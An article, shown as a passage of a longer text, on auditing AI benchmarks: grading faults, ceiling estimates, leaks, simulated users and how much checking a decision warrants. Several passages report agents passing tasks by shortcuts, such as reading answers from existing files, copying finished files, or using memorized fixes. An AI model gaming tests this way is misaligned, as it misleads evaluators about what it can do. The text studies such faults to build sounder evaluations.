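| Claude Code, after manual review | 42 of 44 | 95% |

The benchmark's team had tested every model with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, to make the comparison fair. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who found the grading faults, first switched the scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the model passed 16 more tasks. This raised its score by 36 points, about two-thirds of the total gain.

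Regrading accounts for nearly all of the rest. The team checked eight of Opus 4.5's answers by hand and marked them correct. It also removed one of the 45 tasks, which required a dataset from a web address that no longer works, but removing it could raise the score by at most about two points.

Claude Code had failed ten tasks, so regrading eight of them and removing a ninth should leave one failure, but Kapoor reports two. The agent may have originally passed the removed task, perhaps by finding the answer in an old results file without the missing dataset. Or one of the eight regraded answers may have already counted as a pass.

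The effects of the scaffold and the grading are hard to separate completely because Kapoor doesn't give a regraded score for CORE-Agent. When Nadgir and colleagues tested both scaffolds on the revised benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 82 percent with CORE-Agent and 90 percent with Claude Code, a gap of only 8 points. But the revised benchmark has different tasks, and CORE-Agent had five hours for each one while Claude Code had 45 minutes.

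Replacing CORE-Agent with Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the original benchmark from 44 to 62 percent but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's from 51 to 42 percent. Kapoor suggests that the newer models may be tuned to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and got in the way of stronger ones. A ceiling estimated with a single scaffold may therefore be too low for some models.

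### Why the grading faults appeared so late

CORE-Bench's developers had tried to allow for small differences between runs. They ran each task three times and accepted any number within a 95 percent prediction interval, which for three runs is

mean ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the three results. If the results are 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, the grader accepts anything from about 0.67 to 0.77. But if all three are identical, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. The grader was therefore strictest on the tasks with the most consistent results, where it could reject an answer for a tiny rounding difference.

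The grader rejected some correct answers, but this had little effect while agents were weak, because they gave few correct answers. When the developers built the benchmark, the best accuracy was around 20 percent, and agents often failed because they couldn't install compatible versions of the software.

Suppose 8 of 45 tasks reject correct answers. An agent that can do 20 percent of the tasks will have one or two correct answers rejected, among about 38 failures in total. A reviewer reading those failures at random would have to read about 24 to find one grading fault. An agent that can do 95 percent of the tasks will have only about ten failures, and seven or eight of them will be grading faults. Strong agents also find correct methods that the developers didn't expect, which reveals faults that a weaker agent would never encounter.

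Even the manual review missed many faults. Nadgir and colleagues later used language models to search the agents' logs, including those of successful runs, and checked the results by hand. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. In 20 tasks, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the research, usually by reading it from an existing file. In one of these, it could guess a line's label from its color, because the plotting software assigns colors in a standard order. Four tasks had both kinds of fault, so 31 of the 45 had at least one.

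Some of the passes counted in the 95 percent may therefore have come from shortcuts. The researchers removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10. On the resulting 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent with CORE-Agent, and several other agents missed only one. This shows that every task in the revised benchmark can be passed, though the researchers expect to find more faults.

### Limits from the environment and the budget

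A benchmark's highest achievable score can fall after release, even if nobody edits the benchmark. In OSWorld, website changes broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered the highest achievable score on that section to 72 percent. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment at release and including an automatic solver that shows each task is still possible. Running the solver before every evaluation would catch a changed website before it affected any scores.

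Software updates can also change a task's correct answer. In one CORE-Bench task, the correct answer with Python 3.12 and current libraries differs from the one with Python 3.6, which the original researchers used. Scores can also depend on the scaffold's version. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the revised benchmark was about 40 percent higher with one version of OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with a later one, so evaluators need to report the scaffold's version as well as its name.

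Time limits are harder to judge, because running out of time can be the agent's own fault. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures from runs with different scaffolds and found that 17 were timeouts. In 14 of these, the agent spent its time on repeated failed repairs, and the other three came from slow-running programs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed a software problem and computed the right value, but the 45-minute limit expired before the harness collected the answer.

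Evaluators may also limit the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 25 percent on FrontierMath with a limit of 100,000 tokens and 29 percent with a limit of 1 million. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 had exceeded the lower limit on 3 percent of the problems. The lower limit can therefore directly explain at most three points of the four-point difference, and chance may explain the rest.

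The current version of FrontierMath allows a million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Each program the model runs, and the final program that returns its answer, must finish within 30 seconds. If a model finds a valid method that takes an hour to run, it has to find a faster one. The time limit is reasonable for a test meant to measure mathematical insight, but the score could underestimate what the model can do with more computing power.

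To find out how much a limit matters, an evaluator can rerun only the items on which the system hit it, using a much higher limit. If the system still fails most of them, the limit isn't the main reason for the low score.

### Scores near and above the ceiling

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found material faults in 82 of the 500 tasks. If none of those could be passed, the ceiling would be

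(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6 percent

When OpenAI published the audit in February 2026, the best score was 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier. The best model therefore seemed close to the highest achievable score, with only about 14 passable tasks left.

But some of the 82 tasks may have been passable. GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably by using memorized details. If all 31 were among the 82, and the top-scoring model also passed 31 of the 82, it would have passed about 373 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89 percent. A score of 80.9 percent could therefore mean that the model had solved nearly every sound task or that it had failed about one in nine.

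The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3 percent (about 587 of the 731 public tasks), was higher than the apparent maximum. If models can't pass the tasks that OpenAI judged broken, the maximum is 73 percent by its agent-assisted review and 66 percent by its engineers' count.

Weak tests explain much of the difference, because they don't lower the ceiling. The table removes the tasks whose main problem was a weak test, assuming that these were all among the broken ones:

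| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if no broken task can be passed | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Tasks whose main fault is a weak test | about 30 | about 69 |
| Ceiling if those can be passed | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Other broken tasks the best model passed | at least 26 | at least 36 |

The last row is a minimum, reached only if the model passed every sound task and every task with weak tests. If the model passed only 90 percent of those, it must also have passed about half of the remaining broken tasks.

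The model may have guessed some of the missing requirements. If a hidden test needs a function with a particular name, an agent can sometimes guess the name from the style of the surrounding code. Correct guesses on one broken task in five would explain the minimum in the table, but guessing probably can't account for half of the tasks.

Contamination is another possible explanation, since access to each project's later history was worth about 7 points to Claude Opus 4.6.

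Finally, some "broken" labels may be wrong. The two reviews differed by 49 tasks, and a requirement that seems impossible to infer from the instructions may be obvious to someone who knows the project well. If agents often pass such a task by studying the nearby code, the task was difficult but fair.

OpenAI doesn't say how the best model did on the tasks judged broken, so the published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Reading the model's successful attempts on those tasks could settle the question. If the model opened the later fix, that shows contamination. If it found the required name in a neighboring file, that suggests the task was wrongly judged broken.

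### Two ceiling estimates that models overtook

The science benchmark GPQA is an older example of a ceiling based on human performance. Its developers had experts answer other experts' questions in the same field, and the answers matched the key 65 percent of the time. In about a quarter of the remaining cases, the expert's comments showed that the expert, and not the key, was wrong. Counting those questions as sound gives

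65 + 0.25 × 35 ≈ 74 percent

The 74 percent figure became an estimate of the ceiling, above which differences between models might not reflect scientific ability. But it was for the full GPQA collection, and most evaluators use a subset called GPQA Diamond. The developers selected Diamond for agreement, keeping a question only if both experts matched the answer key, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. Diamond's ceiling was therefore somewhere between 74 and 100 percent.

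Models have since scored well above 74 percent on Diamond, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated." A ceiling of 74 percent was probably too low even for the full collection, since some experts must have made mistakes without realizing it. A model can also exceed the true ceiling by predicting the question writer's errors. For example, if a typo makes a question technically wrong but its intended meaning is obvious, a model can still give the expected answer.

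Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for FrontierMath relied on counting the problems that any model had ever solved. It ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3:

| Number of runs | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling of the number of GPT-5 runs added about one point less than the doubling before, so Epoch AI expected the total solved to stay below 50 percent however many times it ran the model. Adding 95 runs of other models and settings brought the total to 165 problems, or 57 percent. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system did.

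Epoch AI then added about 1 point for problems that more runs of GPT-5 might solve, 6 for ChatGPT Agent and another 6 for all the other models, which gave an upper limit of 70 percent. It assumed that 10 percent of the problems were defective and concluded that the models of the time probably could not solve the other 20 percent.

By September 2026, models had reached 94 percent on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate could still be right, because it covered only the models of 2025 and the 94 percent is for version 2, which includes corrected problems.

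The assumption about defects was the weaker part of the argument. Version 2 corrected or removed 43 percent of the problems in Tiers 1–3. If none of those could be solved in their original form, the ceiling was 57 percent, exactly the share that at least one model had already solved. Even so, it seems unlikely that the models of 2025 could already solve every sound problem, because they solved fewer problems in the harder tiers, which suggests that difficulty still mattered. Some defective problems must also have been solvable, such as those where a model could guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous sentence. But defects probably account for many of the 125 unsolved problems, including many that Epoch AI thought were too hard.

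The defects also made models look further from the highest possible score than they were. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that the best score before the correction was 50 percent, by GPT-5.4 Pro. If the highest possible score was 57 percent, the model would have solved about 87 percent of the sound problems.

### What zero passes in 100 attempts can show

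According to Anthropic, an item that a leading model never passes in many attempts, such as 100, is most often broken. By the rule of three, 0 passes in 100 attempts means the model's success rate on that item is probably below 3 percent, but the item could be either broken or just too hard.

The rule works better when the test is easier for the model. Suppose 10 of 100 items are broken. If a strong model always fails 2 of the 90 sound items, then 10 of the 12 items it never passes are broken. If a weaker model always fails 60 of the sound items, then only 10 of the 70 items it never passes are broken. The rule is therefore much more useful for a test of routine customer-service tasks than for a test of research mathematics.

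Epoch AI chose ten FrontierMath problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times, for a total of 132 attempts per problem. It solved none of them. Epoch AI points out that this can happen even when a problem is solvable. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, so the chance of at least one success in 132 attempts is 12 percent. Given how many of FrontierMath's problems turned out to be defective, several of the ten were probably broken, but the failed attempts can't show which ones.

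*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a clear exception to the rule. The benchmark has 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and an AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, four of five models solved none, and the fifth, GPT-6 Astra, solved two (3 percent). These results don't suggest that the other 66 problems are broken, since mathematicians hadn't solved them either. Because the problems were unsolved, the benchmark can't have reference solutions, and nobody knows the highest achievable score.

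Repeated attempts can also all fail for the same reason. In one CORE-Bench task about drug data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 both failed with CORE-Agent and with their developers' own scaffolds. Both passed with a third scaffold, OpenCode, though it wasn't the best overall for either model. Someone who ran a hundred more attempts with only the first two scaffolds might have wrongly concluded that the task was broken.

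Items with no passes are a good place to start a manual review, especially if they look easy. Before removing one, the evaluator should try it with other models and scaffolds and run the reference solution again. A single pass doesn't prove that an item is sound, because the system may have guessed or remembered the answer.

### When a benchmark is saturated

Some researchers define saturation without estimating the ceiling. Nadgir and colleagues call accuracy saturated when the scores of the top agents are statistically indistinguishable. If *s*₁ is the best score and *s*₅ the fifth best, the condition is

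*s*₁ − *s*₅ ≤ 1.96 × √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m*)

Here *m* is the square root of the number of tasks, which makes the condition easy to meet. On the revised CORE-Bench, 39 tasks count as about six. The top five agents are within 2.6 points of each other, and the condition allows a difference of up to 12.4. Using all 39 tasks would lower that limit to 5.0 points, so accuracy would still count as saturated.

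A tie doesn't show that the agents have reached the ceiling. Five similar agents could all score about 50 percent on a test with a ceiling of 100. A tie can also occur because the test is too small to detect real differences. On a second set of 19 tasks, the condition allows a difference of almost 29 points.

The evidence is much stronger for Tier 4 of FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems in version 2. AI systems have now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Since the answers are very hard to guess, a score of 100 percent is probably reachable, and the best model is already close to it.

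A benchmark with saturated accuracy can still measure other things, such as cost. On the revised CORE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort both scored 97.4 percent, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60 percent less to run.

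## The order of the checks and what to do when one fails

An evaluation's score means little until these checks are done, and their order matters because they depend on each other. Evaluators need to check the items before the grader, because they can't tell whether the grader is right if the answer key is wrong. They then need to check the grader before measuring the floor with a do-nothing agent and the ceiling with a reference solution, because the grader determines whether each one passes.

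Ignoring this order can lead evaluators to correct the same fault twice. Suppose a system solves 80 percent of a test's items, but 10 percent of the answer keys are wrong, so the judge rejects correct answers to those items. The judge makes no other mistakes, so the score is 72 percent. An evaluator who validates the judge first finds a sensitivity of 90 percent and corrects the score to 72 / 0.9 = 80 percent, which is right. If someone then repairs the keys, the raw score rises to 80 percent, and applying the old correction would give 89 percent.

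Contamination depends on the system as well as the test, so evaluators have to look for leaks again with each new model. The item check should still come first, because passing an impossible item is strong evidence of a leak only if someone has confirmed that the item is impossible.

Evaluators can run the checks in a different order, as long as they interpret the results in the order given here. A do-nothing agent takes almost no effort to run, so it makes sense to run it on the first day. In the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd results in early trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

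A late check can also expose a fault in an item, which means returning to an earlier check. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarks as Software* how they repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some tasks had stopped working because software packages or websites had changed. AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, so the researchers relied on a ceiling check, rerunning the reference solutions, and went back to the items based on the results.

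A repaired item has to go through all the checks again. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs treated only the symptom, for example by loosening a text pattern until a rejected answer passed. A looser pattern may also accept wrong answers. Checking ends when a full round leads to no changes.

### Pass conditions and failure rules

A check becomes a gate when evaluators set a pass condition in advance and don't read the score until the test meets it. The conditions below are only examples, since the right numbers depend on the decision:

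| Gate | Input | Example of a pass condition | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items and keys | A random sample of items, plus every flagged item | At most 2 of 100 sampled items are defective | Repair clear mistakes, remove items that experts can't settle, and draw a new sample |
| Leaks | Results on public and private items, and logs of agents' actions | Scores on equally hard public and private items differ by less than 5 points | Use the private items, report a range, or decline to read the score |
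| Grader | Prepared right and wrong responses, plus a labeled sample of real ones | Every prepared response gets the right verdict, and sensitivity and specificity are at least 95 percent | Repair a fixed rule and regrade, or correct a judge's errors statistically |
| Floor | Runs of a do-nothing agent or a guesser | The agent passes at most 2 percent of items, or the guesser does no better than chance | Repair the items, or report separate scores for the affected group |
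| Ceiling | Several runs of every reference solution | Every solution passes every time | Return to the items gate, or report the ceiling beside the score |
| Score | All runs, including crashed ones | At most 1 percent of runs have no verdict | Rerun them once, then report a range |

Repairing an item keeps the test's range of subjects but takes expert time. Removing it is quicker but changes what the test measures if most of the removed items are of one kind. A statistical correction makes sense when the judge's error rates are known.

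A range of scores is useful when nobody can determine whether an attempt succeeded. In *AGIBenchmark*, an evaluation of agents on 24 types of task, Zhu and colleagues planned to rerun any attempt that they couldn't score because of a technical problem. If the attempt still had no result, they would calculate the overall score twice, counting the attempt as a failure and then as a success. In the end they scored every attempt, so they didn't need the range.

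Sometimes the best choice is not to rely on the exact score. In May 2026, METR warned that its estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete are unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks. Evaluators can still conclude from such a result that an agent does very well on the existing tasks, but they can't use it to compare the agent precisely with another strong one.

### An example with 200 tasks

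Suppose an agent passes 104 of 200 tasks, for a score of 52 percent. Evaluators then find several faults, none of which overlap:

| Step | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original result | 104 of 200 | 52.0% |
| Remove 30 defective items, 6 of which the agent passed | 98 of 170 | 57.6% |
| Regrade 12 false rejections and 5 false acceptances | 105 of 170 | 61.8% |
| Remove 8 tasks that no agent can complete | 105 of 162 | 64.8% |
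| Remove 10 tasks that a do-nothing agent also passes | 95 of 152 | 62.5% |

The checks would give the same final score in any order, because no task has two faults. Looking for defective items before grading errors still saves work, since nobody has to regrade answers to the 30 defective items. It would also prevent double counting if a defective item had a grading error too.

An evaluator who stopped checking when the score looked high enough might report 64.8 percent. Someone unsure about the 12 false rejections could report a range of 54.6 to 62.5 percent. The low end is the score if all 12 answers were actually wrong, which would leave 83 correct out of 152.

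The last step assumes that the agent passed all ten tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. If it had failed some of them, the evaluators would have to remove those too. If these tasks test something useful, repairing them would be better than removing them, as with the refusal tasks in τ-bench.

### What happens if auditors check only the failures

Now suppose the evaluators read only the agent's 96 failures. They find 24 of the 30 defective items, all 12 false rejections and all 8 impossible tasks. Removing 32 tasks and adding 12 passes gives

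(104 + 12) / (200 − 32) = 116 / 168 = 69 percent

The score of 69 percent is 6.5 points too high, although every change the evaluators made was correct. They missed the 6 defective items that the agent passed, the 5 false acceptances and the 10 tasks that require no work. If they had instead read only the passes, they would have found only those 21 faults and reported 83 of 184, or 45 percent. The same agent could therefore score 45 or 69 percent, depending on which responses the evaluators read.

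A similar problem arises in medical research with a method called discrepant analysis. Researchers run a new laboratory test and an established one on the same samples, and use a third test only where the first two disagree. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* shows that this usually makes the new test look better than it is. An auditor who checks an AI system's answers only where they differ from the answer key similarly misses the cases where both are wrong.

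Some audits of real benchmarks are more exposed to this problem than others. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is among the most exposed, because it covered only tasks that a model had often failed. The first regrading of CORE-Bench also looked at rejected answers and missed the passing answers that relied on shortcuts. FrontierMath version 2 may have the same weakness if its reviewers didn't check the problems that nobody had flagged.

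Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, is less exposed to this problem. Buchanan and colleagues had AI auditors examine all 89 tasks, and some repairs made tasks stricter by removing undeserved credit. When they tested 19 agents on both versions, the two weakest scored lower after the repairs. But the auditors also used reports from users, and users probably have more reason to complain when a correct solution fails than when a wrong one passes. Five tasks, on which the grader had often rejected valid solutions, accounted for about 63 percent of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks.

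An auditor can also look directly for tests that are too easy to pass. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well the tests for each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 covered the instructions. Claude gave 15 tasks low ratings. Gabor judged two to be false alarms and lacked the expertise to assess three others. In one of the remaining tasks, an agent had to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. The finished files were already in a folder that the agent could read, and the tests checked only the files' contents. An agent could therefore pass by copying the files without merging anything, which an auditor reading only failed attempts would not have noticed.

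Checking only failures does little harm if nearly all the passes are deserved. In the 200-task example, 21 of the 104 passes were undeserved. If only two had been, the resulting score would have been at most about one point too high.

### How to keep repairs fair

The simplest safeguard is to read equal numbers of passes and failures. If the evaluators in the example drew 40 of each at random, they would find about 8 undeserved passes and 18 failures that should not count. Scaling these results to all 200 tasks would give an estimate of about 62.5 percent, with a margin of error of 7 points. The estimate would be rough, but it would require reading only 80 responses.

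They should also sample tasks that their tools didn't flag. Buchanan and colleagues tried their method on 34 random tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. It flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed faults in 12 of them. The reviewers also read the other 20 and found faults that the method missed, including a wrong reference answer and a grader that gave inconsistent results.

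Besides hiding the verdicts, someone can shuffle the passes and failures together and hide the systems' names, so that reviewers can't favor a particular model. Any repair must also apply to every system. Regrading 12 false rejections for one agent but not for an equally good competitor would create a 6-point gap on a 200-task test.

*AGIBenchmark* used several of these safeguards. Before the real runs, Zhu and colleagues tried every task with a model that wasn't part of the comparison. They looked for bugs without inspecting the model's scores, and rewrote two unhelpful error messages. They then froze the code, so that a run would not start if anyone had changed it.

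Afterward, a second scoring program regraded all 1,080 attempts. In every case, it agreed with the original on whether the agent had reached its goal. The two disagreed on 12 other verdicts, such as whether the agent's report matched the evidence. The second program was wrong in nine of these, and the original was too lenient in three. The regrading wasn't fully independent, because Claude Code wrote the second program after helping to build the first and seeing how many attempts passed on each type of task. If Claude Code misunderstood a task the same way both times, the comparison wouldn't show the mistake.

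Rules set in advance can have unwelcome results. One small Nvidia model ended 60 of its 72 attempts with a command in a format that the software didn't recognize. Zhu and colleagues had decided in advance that a text reply without a recognized command would end the attempt, so they kept the resulting scores. They also planned to report the comparison between conditions with this model left out. That seems better than changing the rule after seeing which models it hurts, because readers can compare both results. But the model's low score reflects its compatibility with the software more than its ability to do the tasks.

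### Do errors at different stages multiply?

Several modest faults may add up to a serious one. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban proposes a formula for their combined effect:

*V*ₜₒₜₐₗ ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

Here *V*₁ is how well the tasks represent the target skill, *V*₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real people, and *V*₃ is how well the grading agrees with an independent standard. Each can be at most 1. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the total is at most 0.42. If the total is 0.50 or less, Caban advises against using the score for consequential decisions without independent validation. If it is 0.30 or less, Caban recommends redesigning the evaluation.

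Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound, not a theorem. It assumes that the faults are independent, and it can fail if they aren't. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 30 are defective and the grader misjudges 30. If the two faults are unrelated, about 49 tasks have neither. But if the grader misjudges exactly the defective tasks, 70 have neither, well above the supposed maximum.

The factors also aren't probabilities of the same kind, so it's unclear what their product means. Caban defines *V*₁ by comparing two distributions of tasks, while *V*₃ is an agreement statistic such as kappa. As the fire-safety example showed, kappa can fall by half just because the system being graded improves. *V*ₜₒₜₐₗ would then fall by half too, even though the test has no new fault.

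A low total also doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low, and errors can cancel. The evidence on simulated users illustrates both problems. In many customer-service tests, a language model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had real people play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six success rates with a simulated customer, from 0 to 100 percent, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50 percent by design.

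With participants in the United States, the agent's average success rate was 45.2 percent. The simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, where the agent succeeded 31 percent of the time with people and never with the simulated customer. Part of this gap may be due to chance, because the researchers chose those tasks based on the agent having failed them five times out of five. The simulation overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks, where the agent succeeded 39 percent of the time with people and 60 percent in the simulation.

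The results also differed between groups:

| Customers | Average success | Average gap from the simulation at each difficulty level | Caban's *V*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.0% | – | – |
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points | 0.88 |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points | 0.80 |

For the first group of people, the errors at different levels almost completely cancel, so the simulation gives nearly the right average. For the second group, the simulated average is more than 10 points too high. The values of *V*₂ (0.88 and 0.80) hardly reflect this difference. The choice of simulator also matters. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67 to 76 percent depending on which of four models played the customer.

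In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. Simulated customers tended to be more cooperative and give more information at once. But the agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people than with real people, probably because those models followed the role-playing instructions poorly.

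The people also judged whether the agent had completed their task. Of the conversations the grader failed, they considered 70.6 percent successful, and of those it passed, they considered 33 percent unsuccessful or only partly successful. If these shares apply to the overall pass rate of 63.6 percent, people would count about 68 percent of the conversations as successes. That is close to the grader's figure, but they would disagree with the grader about almost half of the conversations. The people can be wrong too, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the store's policy forbids.

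Caban's estimates for τ-bench mix two parts of the benchmark. *V*₁ is 0.62 because a do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, but *V*₂ comes from the retail tasks. A do-nothing agent passes only 4 to 6 percent of the retail tasks, so the same method would give a *V*₁ of about 0.95 and raise the product of *V*₁ and *V*₂ from 0.55 to about 0.83. Caban doesn't calculate a total for any real benchmark, because *V*₃ is undefined for graders that follow a fixed rule and unmeasured for the others. The formula is a useful reminder to check every stage, but reporting the size and direction of each error is more informative than multiplying the *V* values.

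### Version numbers and repeated checks

A repaired benchmark is a slightly different test, so each version needs its own number and a public list of changes. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench introduced three-part version numbers, like those used for software. When the first number changes, evaluators must rerun their systems, for example because the instructions or time limits are different. When the second changes, only the grader is different, so they can regrade saved responses. When the third changes, they can keep their old results.

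The choice of fix therefore affects how much work has to be redone. If the instructions ask for one space and the test expects two, changing the test only requires regrading the existing outputs, while changing the instructions requires new runs.

Scores from different versions of a benchmark aren't directly comparable, even if every change was an improvement. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, including two that the latest models always solved. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and the developers remove ten of the tasks it passed, its score falls to 78 percent without any change in ability. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also removed two tasks that some models refused to do, which raises the scores of those models.

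The best way to measure the effect of a new version is to run the same systems on both versions. When Buchanan and colleagues did this with 19 agents, the ranking stayed similar, but some agents moved by up to three places and scores changed by up to 12 points. On average, an agent with 60 percent on the old version would score about 64.5 percent on the new one. This average trend isn't a safe way to convert old scores, because Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code scored more than 7 points above it.

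Gabor suggests rerunning systems only on the repaired tasks, which for Terminal-Bench 2.1 would be 28 of 89. A benchmark maintainer objected in a comment that even this is difficult, because companies retire old models and frequent changes make it harder to compare results over time. METR's experience supports the objection. After revising its tasks, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a different scaffold, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend.

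The revision lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time for AI agents' abilities since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR had also switched to new software for running the tests, which made it hard to separate the effects of the revision from those of the software. It therefore ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and concluded that the software explained only a small part of the changes in the estimates.

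Even an unchanged benchmark needs new checks when something around it changes:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A software package or website changes | Reference solutions |
| Someone publishes solutions online | Leaks |
| The evaluator switches to a new version of the judge | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |
| A new model or scaffold works differently or more slowly | Time limits, and samples of passes and failures |
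| A model passes an "impossible" task or scores above the ceiling | The item, leaks and the grader |
| A user reports a fault | The item, and others that share its code |

Time limits are easy to overlook. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with another scaffold, but most of the gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time.

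Changes to outside software often go unnoticed, so evaluators shouldn't wait for someone to report them. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 release note (2026) lists nine tasks that such changes had affected, even though the developers had frozen the main software environment in advance. Rerunning the reference solutions on a regular schedule, not only before an evaluation, would catch many of these faults early.

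## How much checking a decision warrants

Evaluators can always sample more items or label more responses. Another check is worthwhile only if a plausible fault could still change the decision and the loss the check is expected to prevent outweighs the time and money it takes.

### When another check is worth its cost

Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning the value of information. Let *p* be the probability that an undiscovered fault has led to the wrong choice, *q* the probability that the check would reveal it in time, and *L* the loss from the wrong choice. A check with cost *C*, including the cost of any delay, is worth doing if

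*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a company is about to buy the higher-scoring of two customer-service agents. Choosing the worse product would cost it $200,000, and its engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that faults in the test have reversed the ranking. A $4,000 audit would catch such a fault 60 percent of the time. The audit prevents an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.60 × $200,000 = $12,000, so it's worth doing.

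If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a reversal falls to about 4 percent. A second audit, with the same chance of catching what the first missed, would prevent an expected loss of about $5,100. A third would prevent only about $2,100, which is less than it costs. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same subtle errors, so even the second audit may not be worthwhile, and a different kind of check would probably be better value.

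If the company could switch products later for $5,000, the first audit would prevent an expected loss of only $300, so the company should skip it. But if a wrong decision could cause $100 million in harm, a $100,000 check with the same 60 percent success rate is worthwhile even if the chance of a decisive fault is only 0.2 percent.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and the harm from releasing a dangerous system is especially hard to estimate. It's often easier to ask first whether the known faults are large enough to change the decision.

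### What a score shows when some items are defective

Suppose an audit has estimated that a share *d* of the items is defective, but hasn't identified which ones. The system's score *s* combines its pass rate *r* on the sound items with its pass rate *x* on the defective ones:

*s* = (1 − *d*)*r* + *dx*

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*s* − *dx*) / (1 − *d*)

The evaluator doesn't know *x*, but it must be between 0 and 1. If the system passed every defective item, its pass rate on the sound ones is (*s* − *d*) / (1 − *d*), which is the lower bound. If it passed none of them, the rate is *s* / (1 − *d*), which is the upper bound. The evaluator replaces a lower bound below 0 with 0 and an upper bound above 1 with 1.

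If a system scores 60 percent and 30 percent of the items are defective, its pass rate on the sound items is between 43 and 86 percent. That's enough to show that the system meets a 40 percent threshold, but not a 50 percent one.

The lower bound stays above a threshold *t* as long as

*d* < (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

For a score of 60 percent and a threshold of 50 percent, this limit is 20 percent. The evaluator therefore only has to show that less than a fifth of the test items are defective, without finding every one. Finding at most four defective items in a random sample of 50 would be enough, since the upper end of the 95 percent interval would then be about 19 percent. The evaluator can also narrow the range by checking how the system did on items known to be defective. If it passed about a quarter of them, its pass rate on the sound items in the original example is about 75 percent.

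These bounds cover only defective items. Sampling error, leaks and grading errors on sound items can all widen the range.

Comparing two systems is harder. If system A leads system B by *g* and a fraction *d* of the items are defective, A's lead on the sound items could be anywhere from (*g* − *d*) / (1 − *d*) to (*g* + *d*) / (1 − *d*). With a 5-point lead and 10 percent of items defective, A could be anywhere from about 6 points behind to about 17 points ahead.

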